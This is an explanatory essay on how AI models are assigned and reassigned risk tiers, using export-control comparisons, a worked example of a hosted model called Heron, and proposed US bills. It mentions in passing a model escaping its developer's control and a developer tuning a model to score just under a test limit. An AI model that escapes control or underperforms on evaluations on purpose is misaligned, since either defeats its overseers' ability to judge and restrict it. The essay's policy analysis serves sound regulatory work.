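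Two agreements in late 2026 went further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of the evaluation group METR would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

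OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay matters most just before a release, when a critical report could still affect the decision to release.

These agreements cover access and publication, so the companies still set the ratings. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, but requires one only if the trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. The reviewers get 30 days to comment, and Anthropic can't stop them from criticising it in public.

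### Can a company judge its own model?

Self-rating is fast. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within days of the first worrying results, whereas the US Commerce Department used to take weeks to classify a product. A company also knows its own model best. It can test unfinished versions and versions without safeguards, and read how the model reached its answers, which is how OpenAI discovered the flaw in its biology test.

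An AI company that re-tests and re-tiers its own model has a conflict of interest, because it also wants to sell the model. Exporters who classify their own products have the same conflict, and they make mistakes too, but an official can check their classification by measuring the finished machine. Outsiders can test a hosted model thoroughly only if the company lets them.

OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that a company will sometimes give its own model the highest rating, even when that means delay and expense. But OpenAI still released the model 27 days after first raising the alarm. If a Critical rating meant that a company could never sell a model, the company would have a much stronger reason to find that the model fell just short of Critical.

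Outside checks are therefore most useful when a company decides that a model has not crossed a threshold. AISI's test added confidence to a rating that was already the highest possible. If Anthropic was wrong to decide that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the biology threshold, the model has weaker protections than it needs, and people outside the company would find the mistake much harder to discover.

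## A reclassification procedure for AI systems, and where the export control comparison fails

Developers now decide most AI risk tiers themselves, and the laws that apply to developers have gaps when a model changes after release. A regulator could close many of those gaps with a procedure that copies export control practice but changes the parts that failed. The regulator would need the power to set a model's tier and enough technical staff to check a developer's tests.

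### The procedure

1. The regulator defines what it is classifying. The definition should name the weights, tools, scaffolding, safeguards and group of users, because a change to any of these can change what somebody can do with the model. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left this unclear. The weights also need a separate rating without safeguards, since a thief would not have to use the filters on the developer's servers.

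2. The developer keeps a record of each version, with its dates, tools, filters, standing instructions and test results. When US Defense analysts rechecked 103 export classifications, they could not judge 20 of them because documents were missing.

3. The regulator lists the changes that developers must report. As in the US encryption rules, these should be changes to properties that decide the tier, such as new weights, a tool that runs code, a weaker filter or a wider group of users. The list should also include outside events that a developer learns of, such as a serious jailbreak or a much better scaffold.

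4. The developer or an outside evaluator tests the changed system with the best available tools and scaffolding. Machine tool controls moved in this direction when officials began to measure something close to a tool's best possible accuracy. If developers can choose their evaluators, they may pick lenient ones. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones in important cases.

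5. The regulator sets an interim status. A new version normally waits for its result while customers keep using the old one. If someone finds a danger in a version already in use, the regulator can move it up a tier at once, but only for a fixed period and only for the users who create the risk. The June order was fast enough but cut off far too many people.

6. The regulator decides by a deadline and gives written reasons, including what the developer would have to change to get a different result. In GAO's audit, Commerce met its 14-day deadline for classification rulings only 13 per cent of the time, so a missed deadline needs a consequence. For example, the interim status could end unless a senior official publicly extends it once. The developer must also be able to meet the conditions. An opinion article in the Miami Herald described the government's reported demand that Anthropic patch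 every jailbreak as effectively a zero-defect standard.

7. The developer can appeal to officials who did not make the decision, and then to a court. US export law closes off most court review. Outsiders should be able to argue for a higher tier, as the EU's scientific panel can.

8. Every numerical threshold expires after, say, two years unless the regulator renews it with evidence. US officials once left an obsolete computer limit in the regulations for years because they had overlooked it. An expired threshold should stay in force for a few more months, so that a late review doesn't suddenly free every model.

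9. A developer can apply to move a model down, and the regulator also checks at regular intervals whether it should. Congress delayed the correction for commercial satellites by writing their classification into a statute, so legislators should leave the tiers of individual models to the regulator.

### One hosted model over a year

Suppose a company hosts a model called Heron, and the regulator is concerned only with cyberattacks. Testers give Heron 100 attacks to carry out, once with its safeguards off and once with them on. Each time, they count the attacks it completes that no freely downloadable model can.

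If the count with safeguards off is below 10, Heron is in Tier 1 and anyone can use it. If the count is 10 or more with safeguards off but below 10 with them on, Heron is in Tier 2, and the public can use it as long as the safeguards and monitoring stay in place. If the count is 10 or more even with safeguards on, Heron is in Tier 3, and only approved customers can use it. The limit is low because a model may be able to do more than a test shows.

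| Month | Change | Count, safeguards off | Count, safeguards on | Tier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Release without tools | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| February | Bug fix | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| April | Tool for running code | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| June | Fine-tuning on contract law | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| September | Looser filter | 23 | 16 | 3 for the looser version, 2 for the old one |
| December | An open-weight rival catches up | 3 | 3 or fewer | 1 |

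The February fix stops Heron from crashing on long documents. The company records the fix and runs a short automatic test, which shows no change, so Heron stays in Tier 1.

The company reports the code tool in April before releasing it, and customers use the old version until the result arrives. The tool makes Heron much better at attacks, but the safeguards block nearly all of them. Heron moves to Tier 2.

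The company has to run the full test again because training on contracts changes the weights and could weaken the safeguards, even though nobody expects it to affect hacking. The count with safeguards on rises to 5, which is still below the limit, and Heron stays in Tier 2.

In September the company loosens a filter that has been refusing harmless coding requests. It doesn't report the change because it considers it minor. A week later, an outside researcher shows that the filter now lets serious attacks through. The regulator immediately places the looser version in Tier 3, and within hours the company restores the old filter for the public. Full tests confirm the decision two weeks later. The company then offers the looser version to approved security firms. The same weights are now in two tiers, much as officials treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently.

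In December another developer publishes an open-weight model that can complete 20 of Heron's 23 attacks. Heron's company applies for a lower tier. The regulator tests both models with equally good scaffolding and moves both versions of Heron to Tier 1 a month later. The attacks are still dangerous, so the regulator should also warn hospitals and power companies.

### The same model with open weights

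Suppose the company plans to publish Heron's weights in January. Anyone could then remove the safeguards, so Tier 2 is no use. Anyone could also add a code tool on the first day, so the regulator has to test Heron with one before publication. The count is then 24, which puts Heron in Tier 3, so the company should not publish the weights.

If the regulator tests Heron only without tools, it finds 4 attacks and allows publication in Tier 1. The table shows what happens next and compares Heron only with other developers' models.

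| Change | Tier that fits the published copies | What the regulator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 3, as on the day of release | Nothing, and some users never install the fix |
| Tool for running code | 3 | Warn likely targets |
| Fine-tuning | 3, though some copies may become better at attacks | Ask websites to remove the worst versions |
| Removed safeguards | 3, because the tier already ignored them | Nothing that affects existing copies |
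| Rivals catch up | 1 | Stop restricting similar models |

Publication also creates a loophole. Once anyone can download Heron, the regulator will include it in the comparison for every other model, so the company could lower the tier of its own hosted models by publishing one that is equally good at attacks. The regulator should leave an applicant's own open-weight models out of the comparison.

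With open weights, the regulator's only decision with much effect comes before release. That decision has to allow for tools and training methods that people will invent later, and nobody knows how large a safety margin to leave. A wide margin would keep many useful models closed. Toh and Jain list the benefits users would lose, including private use on their own machines, models adapted to neglected languages and less dependence on a few companies. A developer could reduce the guesswork by hosting a model for several months and publishing the weights only if users have found nothing alarming.

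### Tiered schemes and clean records

Several published proposals contain parts of this procedure. Toh and Jain would place a system in the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The regulator could place a system one tier higher until its developer has shown that it is safe. This is a sensible interim status, but it needs a deadline, or a slow regulator could keep a system in the higher tier by not reviewing the evidence.

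*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that companies build for themselves. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve measures, and a single 3 makes it high risk. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member, and users should reassess it after any change in capabilities, tools or setting.

Setting an agent's tier by its highest score ensures that low scores on other measures don't hide one serious danger, but it can put too many agents in the top tier. Long-term memory alone earns a 3, so an assistant that can only read documents but remembers its users ranks as high as an agent that can move money. If each of the twelve measures independently had a 10 per cent chance of a 3, about 72 per cent of agents would be high risk (1 − 0.9¹²).

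Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes rules for banks and other regulated firms that use AI agents to write code. A type of task moves to stricter human oversight as soon as a security incident or anomaly occurs or its scope widens. It can move to lighter oversight only after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5 per cent and approval from compliance staff.

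Raising a system's risk classification quickly and lowering it slowly makes sense when a missed danger does more harm than unnecessary caution. But 20 clean deployments are weak evidence about rare failures. A system that fails in 5 per cent of deployments has about a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row without a failure (0.95²⁰). A clean record is almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe, so an AI regulator should also require tests.

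Kang intends uncertain cases to receive the strictest oversight, but the published algorithm doesn't always ensure that. It assigns code that directly affects customers to the middle tier before it checks how certain the classification is. If nobody is sure whether such code also affects loan approvals, which belong in the strictest tier, the code is still assigned to the middle tier. To prevent this, the algorithm has to check for uncertainty before it assigns the middle tier.

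### Proposed statutes

Two Anthropic proposals and a bill in Congress address some of the same problems. Anthropic's framework would have developers publish a new system card when they release a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. That would probably cover Heron's looser filter. It might not cover the April tool, because the other condition for a new card applies only if a model is materially more capable than anything the developer has already released. A developer that had already released a stronger model could give Heron the tool without meeting that condition, although the framework also mentions major new capabilities elsewhere.

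LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four others introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and that the House sent it to two committees. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a frontier model with a "substantial modification". Examples include a new feature, a new way for customers to fine-tune the model and the release of its weights. The change must also be significant enough to require a risk assessment. This definition is partly circular, because a developer has to judge the risk to learn whether it must assess it. Commerce would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

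The bill requires officials to review its compute threshold at least every two years, but only allows them to raise it. They could therefore adjust for cheaper computing but not for better training methods, which would require lowering the threshold.

The bill also gives a developer less relief when rivals catch up. It excludes information that people can find elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), so an equally capable rival would not qualify Heron for the exclusion. For weapons, however, the bill counts only help that is "not publicly available", so the company could still argue that a freely downloadable model makes the help public.

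The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are closer to the procedure and would come with guarantees for developers, none of which Anthropic had in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would end after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. Each order would state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could get a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

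Anthropic's other proposal would make emergency action much harder. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require Commerce to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

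Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would not defer to Commerce or the outside evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them.

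Heron's looser filter shows the difficulty. The 16 test attacks are a good reason to restrict public access for two weeks, but they probably wouldn't prove that a billion-dollar attack was imminent, so the public could keep using the looser version unless the company acted voluntarily.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it shouldn't be so high that officials never do. He promised to revise the part of the draft bill that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that officials should take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent.

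Mowshowitz has the better argument about timing, since a company can recover from two weeks of lost sales. But Anthropic had just lost two models because of a letter that gave no reasons, so its fear of abuse is also reasonable. Its own June framework lists a compromise in which an emergency restriction takes effect immediately but expires after a set period unless a court upholds it.

It is unclear whether the draft would have prevented the June order. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it doesn't replace export controls.

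### Where the comparison with exports fails

An export is usually a single transfer, and officials can rarely get the item back after a wrong decision. A hosted model is an ongoing service, so a regulator can approve it with conditions and change them later. The regulator can therefore make the first decision faster than it could for a shipment of chips, but a later restriction disrupts people who already depend on the model.

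AI updates also far outnumber list revisions. Wassenaar members amend their lists once a year, but a developer could change a hosted model every week. If ten companies each changed three models weekly, regulators would face 1,560 changes a year. Testing each one for two weeks would take 60 teams working all year. If only one change in 20 needed a full test, three teams would be enough. The procedure therefore depends heavily on a good list of reportable changes, which is hard to write because nobody can be sure in advance which changes affect dangerous abilities.

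Capability is harder to measure than speed. An official can calculate a chip's TPP with one multiplication, while two competent teams may get different scores from the same model. Chance also affects the score. If Heron had a 10 per cent chance of completing each of the 100 attacks, it would usually complete between 4 and 16. The regulator should repeat any test with a result near the limit, and keep the stricter tier until the results are clear.

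Model weights also differ from chips because copying them costs almost nothing. A smuggler who wants a thousand chips has to buy and move all of them, but someone who steals a model's weights once can make as many copies as they want. Chip controls can still do some good if a few shipments get through, whereas a single theft can defeat a control on weights. The thief still needs chips to run the copies, so chip controls can limit how widely people use a stolen model.

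### Objections

A small company might find nine steps too much work. A compute threshold can exempt most small developers, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a small company can make a dangerous model by fine-tuning a large one, and it should have to report that kind of change even if it is exempt from regular audits.

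Companies may also design their systems around the tiers. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that fixed risk categories encourage this, and that harm then moves to places regulators don't watch while the paperwork looks better. The paper offers no measurements, but Nvidia did design chips for China to fit under an export limit. Heron's developer could likewise train it to complete nine attacks and fail the rest. Regulators can make this harder by keeping the test tasks secret, replacing them often and considering other evidence when a score looks suspicious, but they can't stop a developer from moving to a country without such rules.

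Over-classification may be harder to prevent than under-classification, because the public will blame an official who clears a dangerous model, but few people will notice a harmless one that stays restricted. Deadlines and expiry dates help. The regulator should also publish how many models it moves to a higher or lower risk class each year. If it never moves any to a lower class, the process for doing so probably isn't working.

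Officials also have good reasons to keep detailed test results secret, since someone could use them to learn how to carry out an attack. But the developer has to know what to fix. The regulator can publish the tier, the limit and the general reason, and show the developer the failed tests in confidence. A judge hearing an appeal should see the full results.
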